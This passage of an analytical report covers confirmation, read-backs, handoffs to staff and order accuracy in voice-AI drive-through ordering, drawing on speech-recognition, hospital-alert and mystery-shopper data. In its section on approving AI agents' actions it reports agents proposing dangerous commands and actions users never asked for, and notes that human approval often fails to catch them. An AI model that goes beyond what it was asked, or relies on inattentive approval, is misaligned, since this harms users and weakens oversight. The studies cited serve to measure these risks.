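|---|---|---|
| Passed in all three conditions, range across configurations | 14–41% | 37–54% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, very high reasoning | 20.0% | 38.5% |

The procedure raised the share of tasks passed in all three conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. In regular calls alone, it raised success by 15 to 37 points. The tasks were the same under both sets of instructions, so this is good evidence that the procedure as a whole caused the improvement.

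Passing in all three conditions is hard, and an agent can fail by chance. Ray and Barres repeated the regular calls three times with the very-high-reasoning version of GPT-Realtime-2 and the prescribed procedure. The model passed about 75% of the tasks each time, but only 51.5% of them all three times.

Results varied widely with the type of value. When the agents decided how to check, they passed 60% of the date tasks in all three conditions, 47% of the phone number tasks and 43% of the time tasks, but only 2% of the medicine name tasks. The agents didn't have a list of possible medicines, whereas a restaurant can give its system the menu. Quantities are probably closer to dates and times, though "fifteen" and "fifty" are still hard to tell apart.

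Calls that collected several values were more likely to contain a mistake. With three values to collect, the agents got 75% of individual values right but all three right in only 53% of calls. In a related test, the software checked each value before the agent moved on and let it retry if the value was wrong, which raised the share of completely correct calls from 64% to 82%. An ordering system can't fully copy this because it has no correct order to compare with, but it can check each item against the menu before moving on.

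### Checking a value without repairing it

The agents that decided for themselves which values to check were somewhat able to pick out likely errors. They checked difficult values more often than easy ones. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini also checked about half of the right values and a somewhat larger share of the wrong ones, but most of the wrong values they checked stayed wrong.

| | GPT-Realtime-2, very high reasoning | Gemini | Grok |
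|---|---|---|---|
| Values wrong at first | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| Wrong values that the agent checked | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| Checked errors that it repaired | 27% | 37% | 24% |
| All wrong values repaired after a check | 18% | 24% | 23% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Grok checked almost everything but repaired about the same share of its wrong values as Gemini. Grok's higher success rate came mostly from getting more values right at first. After a check, the agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one.

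None of the agents checked more often with the caller voice it handled worst, either, even though success in regular calls was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with that voice than with the agent's best one. A restaurant shouldn't assume that a voice agent will check more often when it has trouble with a customer's accent.

Ray and Barres studied 347 values that the agents first got wrong to see which checks preceded a successful repair. The final value was right in 10% of cases with no check, 26% with only a read-back, 24% with only spelling and 35% with both.

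The agents chose which checks to use, so this doesn't show that using both raises the repair rate to 35%. They may have asked for spelling mainly when a name was difficult, which would make spelling look less effective than it is. They may also have completed both checks mainly in calls that were already going well, which would make the combination look more effective than it is. Researchers would have to assign the checks at random to rule this out. The comparison between the two sets of instructions doesn't have this problem, but it can't show which part of the procedure helped.

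The simulated callers were also unusually cooperative. They gave the value when asked, spelled it correctly and confirmed or corrected whatever the agent read back. Real customers may be distracted, miss a mistake or lose patience and drive forward.

The callers also didn't have to make out the agent's speech, because Ray and Barres deliberately left out a recognizer on the caller's side. An agent's mispronunciation therefore couldn't mislead them. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the agents' utterances had a clear speech defect, such as a missing or mispronounced word. In a real read-back, such a defect could hide a mistake or make the customer object to a correct item.

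If customers object to 90% of wrong readings, as RoomLine's users did after explicit questions, and the system then repairs 37% of those, Gemini's rate, it would repair about 33% of wrong readings overall (0.90 × 0.37). That is far below the 90% assumed in the first threshold calculation for a $4 burger. Food orders should be easier to repair than email addresses and medicine names, so the actual rate is probably higher, but a restaurant should measure it before relying on confirmation.

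### Read-backs between people

In an ordering system, the software repeats the order and the customer has to catch any mistakes. Similarly, when a hospital laboratory phones a ward with a dangerous test result, the person taking the call may repeat it so that the laboratory can catch mistakes. Pilots repeat instructions from air traffic controllers for the same reason.

Repeating a message is better evidence of understanding than saying "okay". Novick and Sutton (1994), in *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems*, studied telephone calls in which a person gave drivers directions. One driver, told to go north on Speer Boulevard, replied "Okay. I want to go right on Speer?" The correct turn was left. The "okay" showed only that the driver was apparently satisfied. The mistake came out because the driver also said which way they planned to turn.

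Hospitals vary widely in their use of read-back. *Critical insights* cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical laboratory results included a read-back. In a survey of Nigerian laboratories, *Critical values notification*, only 9 of the 38 that reported such results by phone had a read-back policy.

*Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 people at one hospital, and the typical doctor or nurse agreed that read-backs significantly reduce communication errors. They also tended to agree that finding the time was a significant barrier, and nurses agreed most strongly.

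These figures cover use and opinion. They don't measure how often a read-back reveals a mistake or how often the listener misses one. If 100 of 1,000 read-backs contain a mistake and listeners notice 60, the procedure prevents 60 errors, but the other 40 go through apparently confirmed. Counting only the corrections would leave out those 40 and make the procedure look successful.

Errors can go unreported in air traffic control too, because a controller who doesn't notice that a pilot has read back the wrong altitude has no reason to report it. Someone has to compare recordings of the original message, the read-back and the reply to find these errors. A restaurant could do the same with a random sample of its orders, including those in which the customer only said yes.

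## What confirmation costs and when people stop checking

A confirmation question takes time, which can lengthen the queue and irritate customers. It also depends on their attention. People who have confirmed many correct orders may start confirming wrong ones, and then each question takes just as long but catches fewer mistakes.

### Seconds at the speaker

Suppose each order occupies a drive-through speaker for 60 seconds and another car is always waiting. The speaker then serves 3,600 / 60 = 60 cars an hour. Ray and Barres's checking procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to a phone call. If confirmation adds a similar 24 seconds to every order, the speaker serves 3,600 / 84 ≈ 43 cars an hour.

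The loss is smaller if the kitchen takes longer than ordering at the speaker, because a line of cars moves only as fast as its slowest stage.

| Kitchen time per car | Cars an hour without confirmation | Cars an hour with 24 more seconds at the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 60 | 43 |
| 75 seconds | 48 | 43 |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 40 |

With the slowest kitchen, the restaurant loses no sales. Customers spend longer at the speaker, but they would otherwise have spent most of that time waiting further along the lane.

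Extra questions can also lengthen the queue when the speaker still has spare capacity. If cars arrive at random and every order takes the same time S, the average wait to reach the speaker is

ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time that the speaker is busy. With 40 cars an hour and 60-second orders, ρ is 0.67 and the average wait is 1 minute. With 84-second orders, ρ is 0.93 and the wait is 9.8 minutes. A lunch rush might end before the queue got that long, and some drivers would leave.

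Asking less often avoids most of this delay. If only one order in five takes the extra 24 seconds, the average order takes 64.8 seconds and about 56 cars an hour can order at the speaker. Asking a five-second question on every order has almost the same effect.

The earlier threshold calculations used a cost of $0.10 per question. If the speaker is the bottleneck and each car brings in $4 of profit, a five-second question costs 5/60 × $4 ≈ $0.33 in lost sales. For a $4 burger and a repair rate of 0.9, the threshold then falls from 0.972 to 0.907, so the restaurant should ask fewer questions during a rush. But a wrong order may also cost more then, because a car waiting at the window for a replacement holds up everyone behind it.

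### Whether customers mind being asked

There seem to be no published customer ratings of drive-through systems that confirm often, and the evidence from other systems is mixed. TOOT's callers preferred the version that confirmed every answer, but that version also misheard them less. Walker cited studies in which confirming everything made users less satisfied.

People may welcome questions that save them from redoing work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People checked the work only at the end in one condition and also at intermediate points in the other. A model chose those points to minimize the total time spent on checking and repairs. The intermediate checks reduced average task time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

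But people don't necessarily want to check everything. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier interviews with eight people, one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Early checks also help less with a food order than with an agent's work, where a mistake in the third step can spoil the next twenty. A wrong number of nuggets doesn't affect the other items in the order.

Many people say they want a system to ask before it acts, especially when money is involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people set rules for a simulated AI assistant in four areas: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. For each area, they could let the assistant act, make it ask first or forbid it to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about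 money. These choices may overstate how much they would like answering the questions, because choosing "ask" takes no effort until the questions arrive.

A separate group had to approve all 18 of the assistant's actions. Their ratings of effort and sense of control did not differ reliably from those of the group with rules, who answered about 11 prompts on average. But this was a single session of about eleven minutes, and a customer with hungry children in the car might be less patient.

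A slow reply may annoy users more than a confirmation question does. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers used a virtual assistant that a person secretly operated. They rated its understanding at about 4 out of 5, but its pace and speed of response at about 2.8. This is weak evidence about confirmation, since the ratings covered the whole conversation.

A restaurant could measure annoyance in its own recordings. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists possible signs of dissatisfaction with a voice assistant, including interrupting it, cancelling, leaving, rephrasing a request and starting a reply with "no" or "I said". The restaurant could add a confirmation question to a random half of its orders and compare how often these signs occur with and without the question. It should look separately at orders the system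 heard correctly, because a customer who says "I said fifteen" may be annoyed by the mishearing rather than the question.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. A regular customer whose last twenty read-backs were correct may stop listening to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. It can affect a first-time customer, who may say yes to "Fifty nuggets, is that right?" because they assume the computer got the order right.

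Asking less often should reduce habituation, but it may do little about automation bias. Habituation is probably worse for employees than for customers, because a customer might hear one or two questions per visit, while an employee who approves doubtful orders could see hundreds in a shift.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), people repeatedly dismissed the same pop-up message on a computer before part of its text changed. With an ordinary pop-up, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Making people wait before they could dismiss the message helped. Repetition still weakened some designs, but not the two that made people interact with the text that changed.

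Habituation can also spread from routine messages to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people got used to a frequent notification that had nothing to do with security. They then paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to follow it. The researchers attribute this to people treating both as the same kind of message, rather than to fatigue. If a drive-through asks "Is that right?" after every sauce and special offer, customers may answer automatically when it asks about fifty nuggets. Wording the important question differently might help, although the experiment didn't test this with speech.

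### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital ordering software warns doctors about problems such as potentially harmful drug interactions, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override an average of 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%.

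A doctor may reasonably override an alert because they know the patient has taken both drugs safely before, or because they plan to monitor the patient. These were the most common reasons for overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues. Experts judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

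The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are paying attention. Suppose 150 of 1,000 alerts point to real problems, and two doctors each override 800. The first reads every alert and overrides only false alarms. The second overrides alerts at random, including about 120 of the real ones. Similarly, customers who say yes to 95% of confirmation questions may or may not be listening.

False alarms may be partly why doctors stop paying attention to alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that they can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than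 those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses with more alerts may have worked on busier wards, which could explain both findings.

Even when alerts change what people do, they may not prevent much harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies covering 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but didn't significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimate was consistent with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase.

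### Approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command on somebody's computer, much as an ordering system might ask an employee to approve fifty nuggets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

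Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits habituation, though tiredness could also have contributed. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so repetition can't be the main reason they approved them. Some may have trusted the agent or not understood the command, and others may not have cared, since they weren't working on their own code.

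Customers should do better than this, because they know how many nuggets they want and don't need expertise to spot a wrong number. RoomLine's users objected to 90% of wrong values when asked directly. An employee who approves an order without having heard it is more like the testers.

Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This may mean people check plans more carefully than single commands, but plans may also be wrong more often. As with drug alerts, most approvals were probably correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

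Some people turn confirmation prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, actions went through without individual approval, in some cases because users had turned on a mode that allows everything. Without that mode, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Employees with too many orders to approve might take a similar shortcut, as Citigroup's trader did by dismissing hundreds of warnings with one button.

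Yan's study tested people without software backgrounds on everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40% of these extra ones. One of them, calling the airport to confirm a flight, was arguably sensible, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Customers might likewise accept an unwanted upgrade because it sounds helpful.

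### Asking only about doubtful or costly items

Suppose 3% of readings are wrong. If the system asks about every reading, the right answer is "yes" 97 times out of 100, and customers learn that they don't need to listen. If it asks only about low-scoring readings, and half of those are wrong, as in the test of nine recognizers by Kuhn and colleagues, customers have a much better reason to pay attention.

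The tests so far give this argument only limited support. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action. But they approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40%. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. The two groups weren't strictly comparable, because people with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later. Still, there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

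Some hospitals reserve their strictest alerts for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert stopped a prescription at one hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

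The mandatory alerts probably did well partly because they were harder to get past and concerned more serious problems, so the figures don't show that having fewer strict alerts made doctors more attentive. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* reviewed alternative designs, including alerts ranked by risk. Only tailoring alerts to the separate roles of pharmacists and prescribers seemed to make prescribers accept more of them. A restaurant could try something similar by asking customers what they want and employees what the kitchen can make.

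According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is design advice rather than a test result. The time saved by asking fewer questions is easy to calculate, but the idea that people pay more attention when asked less often is still mostly a plausible guess.

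Selective questions could also make people less careful about the items they aren't asked about. The highlighting that Kuhn and colleagues tested affected which errors people corrected, but not how many. A customer who is asked about the nuggets might similarly assume the burgers are right.

### Naming the doubtful detail

A customer who hears "Was that fifty nuggets?" knows what to check, which "Is that right?" leaves unclear. The best test of this idea again comes from research on AI agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, for example because the file contained data the user had said not to send.

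Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth organized the same information and stated the combined consequence.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
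|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe actions as the prompts became more informative, but they took longer and rejected slightly more safe actions. With only 20 people per prompt, chance could explain some of the differences. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with showing the full log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

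A spoken question can name the detail without taking 17 seconds longer, because "Was that fifty nuggets?" is about as short as "Is all of that right?". The system could also state a consequence, as in "That's fifty nuggets, so five boxes of ten." Someone who wanted fifteen might notice "five boxes" even if they misheard "fifty" as "fifteen". Hossain and colleagues tested written prompts, so for speech this is only design advice.

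### Making people restate the quantity

People have to think about a quantity to restate it, but they can say "yes" without listening. The pop-up experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues support this, because the designs that kept working after people had seen them repeatedly were the ones that made people interact with the important text.

Hospitals have tested a similar method to stop doctors from placing orders for the wrong patient. In a randomized trial by Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, some staff had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. Others saw the patient's details and confirmed them with one click, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, and a third group had no check. Both checks reduced errors. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016)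 quotes a 41% reduction from re-entering the details and reports a 35% reduction at another hospital over eight weeks.

Both results include only mistakes that people noticed, because Adelman and colleagues counted orders that a doctor quickly withdrew and then placed for a different patient.

Re-entry added 6.6 seconds per ordering session in Adelman's trial. In the emergency department it added 6.2 seconds on average, and 4.0 for staff who were used to it. If every drive-through order took 6.6 seconds longer and the speaker was the bottleneck, a lane that served 60 cars an hour would serve 54. Restating therefore makes more sense for a doubtful or expensive quantity than for every item.

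A display may catch some mistakes without taking extra time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* analysed more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the software showed the patient's photograph. The study was not randomized, so patients with and without photographs may have differed in other ways. For an order of five boxes of nuggets, a restaurant could try showing a picture of five boxes next to the number.

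Restating works less well by voice than by keyboard, because the recognizer may make the same mistake twice, such as writing "fifty" both times. If restaurant customers let about 10% of wrong values pass after a direct question, as RoomLine's users did, restating would catch more mistakes than a direct question would only if the recognizer repeated its error less than 10% of the time. Asking for digits or a tap on a screen should help, but there seems to be no published test of either method with food orders.

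## Handing the order to an employee

If the system can't settle an order with the customer, an employee can take over, which is called a handoff. In test visits to US drive-throughs in 2025, 95% of orders with a handoff were correct, compared with 81% when the software took the whole order. But only about 25 orders had a handoff, so the true difference could be much smaller.

### How an employee takes over

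Taking orders over a headset during the dinner rush is the hardest job at a Taco Bell, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). With voice AI, an employee can still wear the headset while making food or taking payments, and speak to the customer when necessary.

A restaurant can have this employee listen to every order, or have the software call them when it needs help. An employee who listens can catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected. But listening takes attention even when nothing goes wrong, and automation bias could lead the employee to trust the software too much.

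An employee who joins only when called can do other work until then, but won't have heard the order. The software should therefore show the employee the draft order, including which items the customer has confirmed and which interpretations the customer has rejected. If the screen shows two confirmed cheeseburgers and a rejected "fifty nuggets", the employee can ask "How many nuggets was that?" Retaking the whole order would take longer and could introduce mistakes in the burger order, which the customer has already confirmed.

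The software also has to stop talking and stop changing the draft order. If the employee enters fifteen nuggets while the voice agent is still processing the customer's last sentence, the order may include them twice. Google Cloud's event for an employee cutting in could help prevent this. The employee should then read the order back, because people also confuse "fifteen" and "fifty".

### When to hand over

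| Trigger | What the employee can do | How to need fewer of these handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Take the order | Make the automated service better |
| The system has failed repeatedly | Listen and ask in their own words | Ask for digits or a tap on the screen |
| An item is unavailable | Suggest a replacement | Update the menu as soon as the item runs out |
| The customer wants an unusual change or has a question | Check with the kitchen | Add common requests to the menu data |
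| The quantity is over the limit | Check that the order is genuine | Review the limit |

A customer's request for a person is the easiest trigger to handle, and the system should transfer the order immediately. One customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water reportedly did so to reach an employee, and he wouldn't have needed to if asking for one had worked.

Employees can prevent some handoffs by giving the software better information. Bojangles' voice agent, Bo-Linda, can use information from the staff to tell customers which items have run out and how long to expect to wait, according to Intouch Insight's *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025). A customer who learns immediately that there are no nuggets can choose something else without an employee's help.

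For repeated failures, the restaurant has to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose another attempt takes 8 seconds and a handoff takes 20. If the attempt works with probability q, trying again before handing over takes an average of

8 + (1 − q) × 20 seconds

This is less than 20 seconds only if q is above 0.4. In the TOOT calls, callers' first, second and third attempts at a correction succeeded roughly 57%, 43% and 37% of the time. At those rates, the system should hand over after the second failed correction.

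When the employee is busy and a handoff takes 60 seconds, another attempt saves time on average if it has more than a 13% chance of working. The customer may still prefer to wait for a person, since repeating "fifteen" is more annoying than sitting quietly for the same length of time.

### Remote agents

The person who takes over doesn't have to be in the restaurant. Suppose 20 restaurants each serve 40 cars an hour, a fifth of the orders need help, and each handoff takes 40 seconds on average. An individual restaurant has only about five minutes of this work an hour, but its employee has to be available whenever a handoff comes. A shared team can handle the 160 handoffs an hour with a few people:

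| Remote agents | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 min 31 s |
| 3 | 11 s |
| 4 | 2 s |

These waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that handoffs occur at random and vary in length. Two agents would be busy 89% of the time, so customers would wait too long. Waits would be even longer if rain or a football match brought a rush to all 20 restaurants at once.

A remote agent can listen to a recording and correct "fifty" to "fifteen" without speaking to the customer, but can't see a minibus full of children or ask the cook about a broken fryer. Everyone at the restaurant may also be unaware of the agent, which makes it hard to tell how much of the work the software is doing.

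Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to US drive-throughs, disclosed in 2023 filings that off-site agents in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking. The vast majority of orders through the version running on Presto's own technology had required human intervention.

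The SEC also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company supplied the speech recognition in its earlier units. The SEC didn't impose a fine. Presto still sells voice ordering, and QSRweb reports that the company has raised $10 million to expand.

Having people check doubtful orders is fine, and remote checking may well have made Presto's orders more accurate. The problem was the claim that the software didn't need people. A restaurant comparing suppliers should ask whether they count help from remote agents as an "intervention" or only help from the restaurant's own staff. A supplier that counts only the staff's help can report no interventions even when a remote agent corrects every order.

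### Accuracy after a handoff

The market research company Intouch Insight sends mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, to drive-throughs every year. For its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), the shoppers made 120 visits in June and July 2025 to restaurants with voice AI, 40 at each of three chains. They also made 2,145 visits for the main study, which covered 13 chains.

| Who took the order | Share of AI visits | Orders right | Shoppers satisfied |
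|---|---|---|---|
| AI took the whole order | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| AI started, then an employee took over | 21% | 95% | 95% |
| AI only greeted the customer | 7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Main study | – | 87% | 91% |

Staff most often took over because the AI couldn't handle a customization, answer a question or process an unavailable item. Those orders were probably harder than average, which makes the 95% more impressive. But the 81% comes from only about 86 visits and the 95% from about 25, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 72–88% and 80–99%). If handoffs made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

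The restaurants also didn't choose at random which orders to hand over. An order can be handed over because somebody notices a mistake, so unnoticed mistakes would be more common among the orders that the AI took alone, even if employees were no better at taking orders. Shoppers may also have checked more carefully after hearing the system struggle.

Accuracy would not necessarily reach 95% if employees took every order. In the main study, where employees took most of the orders, it was only 87%. The figures for the AI visits also imply that when an employee took the order from the start after an AI greeting, only about five of roughly eight orders were right. Eight visits are far too few to judge those employees, but 25 visits is also a small sample.

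Intouch Insight measured accuracy by asking shoppers whether the restaurant had filled the order correctly and completely, including special requests. If the AI recorded "no onions" and the cook added onions anyway, the order counted as wrong. An employee at the speaker can't prevent that mistake, though one at the window might catch it.

Customization accounted for 62% of the incorrect AI orders. This suggests that a restaurant could catch more errors by having employees check unusual changes first, even when the recognizer's confidence scores are high. A cheeseburger with three changes probably needs an employee's attention more than a plain one.

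### The 2026 results

In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers got the right order on 90.8% of visits to restaurants reported to have voice AI, up from 82.5% in 2025. They again made 120 of these visits, this time at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Accuracy in the main study also rose, to 89.3%.

The improvement at the AI locations could be partly luck. With 120 visits each year, it amounts to a rise from 99 correct orders to 109, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

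The 90.8% also isn't the AI's accuracy, because it appears to cover all 120 visits, and the AI took some or all of the order on only 92. Employees presumably took the whole order on the other 28. The figure matches 109 right orders out of 120, and no whole number out of 92 rounds to it. If employees got all 28 of their orders right, then 81 of the other 92 were right, or 88%. If they got 25 right, about the main study's rate, then 84 of the other 92 were right, or 91%.

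The AI completed 77 orders from beginning to end. Whether this is an improvement depends on which visits count:

| Share of orders that the AI completed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Of all 120 visits | 72% | 64% |
| Of visits on which it took at least part of the order | 77% | 84% |

The second row better measures how often the AI could finish the orders it started. The first row also depends on how often the restaurant had the AI switched on, which may have more to do with staffing or maintenance than with speech recognition.

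PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It cites QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report for the claim that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee, double the previous year's rate. This claim appears to come from the same research, since it concerns mystery shoppers' visits to the same three chains. But 77 orders are 64% of 120 and 84% of 92, and neither is close to 40%.

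The previous year's figures don't match either. If 40% is double the earlier rate, that rate was 20%, but Intouch Insight reported 72% for 2025. The 40% must therefore use a narrower definition or a different set of visits. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) lists a section called "Automation vs. true AI ordering", so the lower figure may exclude some simpler kind of automation, though this is only a guess. The 77 of 120 figure is safer because it includes both counts.

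Even when the AI completes an order, the customer may have found the process difficult. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order in 2026, compared with 34% at AI locations in 2025. Of those who dealt with the AI, 63% found it easy and 21.7% found it difficult.

Repeating an order probably adds a good deal of time to a visit. In the 2025 main study, visits where customers didn't have to repeat themselves were 1 minute and 25 seconds shorter on average. Repeating doesn't account for all of that difference, since large and complicated orders take longer anyway and are more likely to need repeating. Total times in 2026 were almost the same with and without AI, at 5:14 for the AI locations and 5:15 for the same chains in the main study.

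One shopper in 2026 wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal. The AI apparently kept the default fries and added the chili, so the shopper "received and paid for an extra side". A quantity limit wouldn't flag this order, and an employee who hadn't heard the customer would have no reason to step in.

Reading the whole order back might have caught it. In the 2026 main study, 85.3% of visits included confirmation on a screen or by spoken read-back. A confirmation screen was present on 44.4% of visits, so at least 40.9% relied on speech. Confirmation is evidently common when employees take orders, but more than one order in ten was still wrong. Some of these errors happened in the kitchen, and Intouch Insight's published summary doesn't compare accuracy with and without confirmation.

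### Few handoffs can mean missed mistakes

A supplier can reduce handoffs by making its software better at taking orders, or by making it hand them off less readily. A restaurant therefore needs to measure accuracy as well, as an earlier set of 120 visits by Intouch Insight shows. In January 2025, shoppers visited each of three chains 40 times and asked for at least one customization per order.

| Chain | Visits on which staff stepped in | Orders right | Shoppers who found the AI "easy and smooth" |
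|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% |
| 2024 benchmark | – | 89% | – |

Bojangles had the fewest handoffs and the smoothest conversations, but the lowest accuracy, 11 percentage points below the benchmark. The percentages correspond to one handoff and nine wrong orders, so at least eight of the wrong orders went through without an employee stepping in.

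Taco Bell and Wendy's had almost the same handoff rate, but their accuracy differed by 13 points, so the handoff rate alone would have been a poor guide to which chain got more orders right. The comparison doesn't show that more handoffs improve accuracy, because the chains differed in their menus, kitchens and software.

With only 40 visits per chain, these results are also rough. The 95% interval for Bojangles' accuracy runs from about 62% to 88%. The benchmark is an average for ten chains in summer 2024, so it doesn't show how accurate Bojangles' own employees would have been. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* gives the 3% and the 11-point shortfall without naming the chain. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* names Bojangles and praises its low handoff rate, but leaves out its accuracy. The article strongly favours Hi Auto, which supplies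 Bojangles' system.

Across the three chains, employees stepped in on 26 of the 120 visits. The AI completed 89 orders without help, and the other five visits fall in neither group. Of the shoppers who went through a handoff, 42% blamed glitches in the system. One said the AI had added five salads to their order. After the shopper objected, an employee checked that they wanted only one of each item. In another case, an employee came on and said, "We got you, sir," after the shopper had tried to change an item and repeatedly heard that the change wasn't available.

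The customer with five salads noticed the mistake, but another customer might not. Checking a random sample of recordings, as with read-backs, would show how many mistakes go unnoticed, provided the sample includes orders that never reached an employee. The restaurant could then count necessary handoffs, unnecessary handoffs, wrong orders that the system should have handed over, and correct orders that it completed alone.

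Suppose 20 of every 100 orders would be wrong without help, and employees correct every wrong order they receive. One system hands over 3 orders, including 2 that would have been wrong, and leaves 18 wrong. Another hands over 30, including 15 that would have been wrong, and leaves 5 wrong. The first system hands over a tenth as many orders but leaves more than three times as many wrong.

### Where the chains stand

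Taco Bell has expanded voice ordering since its reported rethink in 2025. Revell reports that Taco Bell has restaurants with the technology in 38 states and that Omilia supplies it. Taco Bell says workers at these restaurants quit less often, which it links to no longer having to take every order over a headset. But restaurants that received the system early may have differed from the others in pay, management or location, which could also explain the lower turnover.

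Lower turnover could improve handoffs, since experienced employees know the menu. But employees who rarely take orders may get slower at it. A restaurant could have employees take all the orders for part of each shift to keep in practice, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

The burger chain Checkers & Rally's has some of the largest figures. PYMNTS reported in December that the chain's system takes 1.1 million orders a month and had handled more than 11 million in 2026. The chain plans to have it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. Customers can switch between English and Spanish within an order.

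The share of the chain's orders that need help from the crew has halved since January. This is also a company figure, and without the starting rate it could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. "Crew" may also exclude remote agents, although there is no sign that Checkers & Rally's uses them to hide interventions. Without knowing how accurate the AI's completed orders are, we can't tell whether customers are getting the right food more often.

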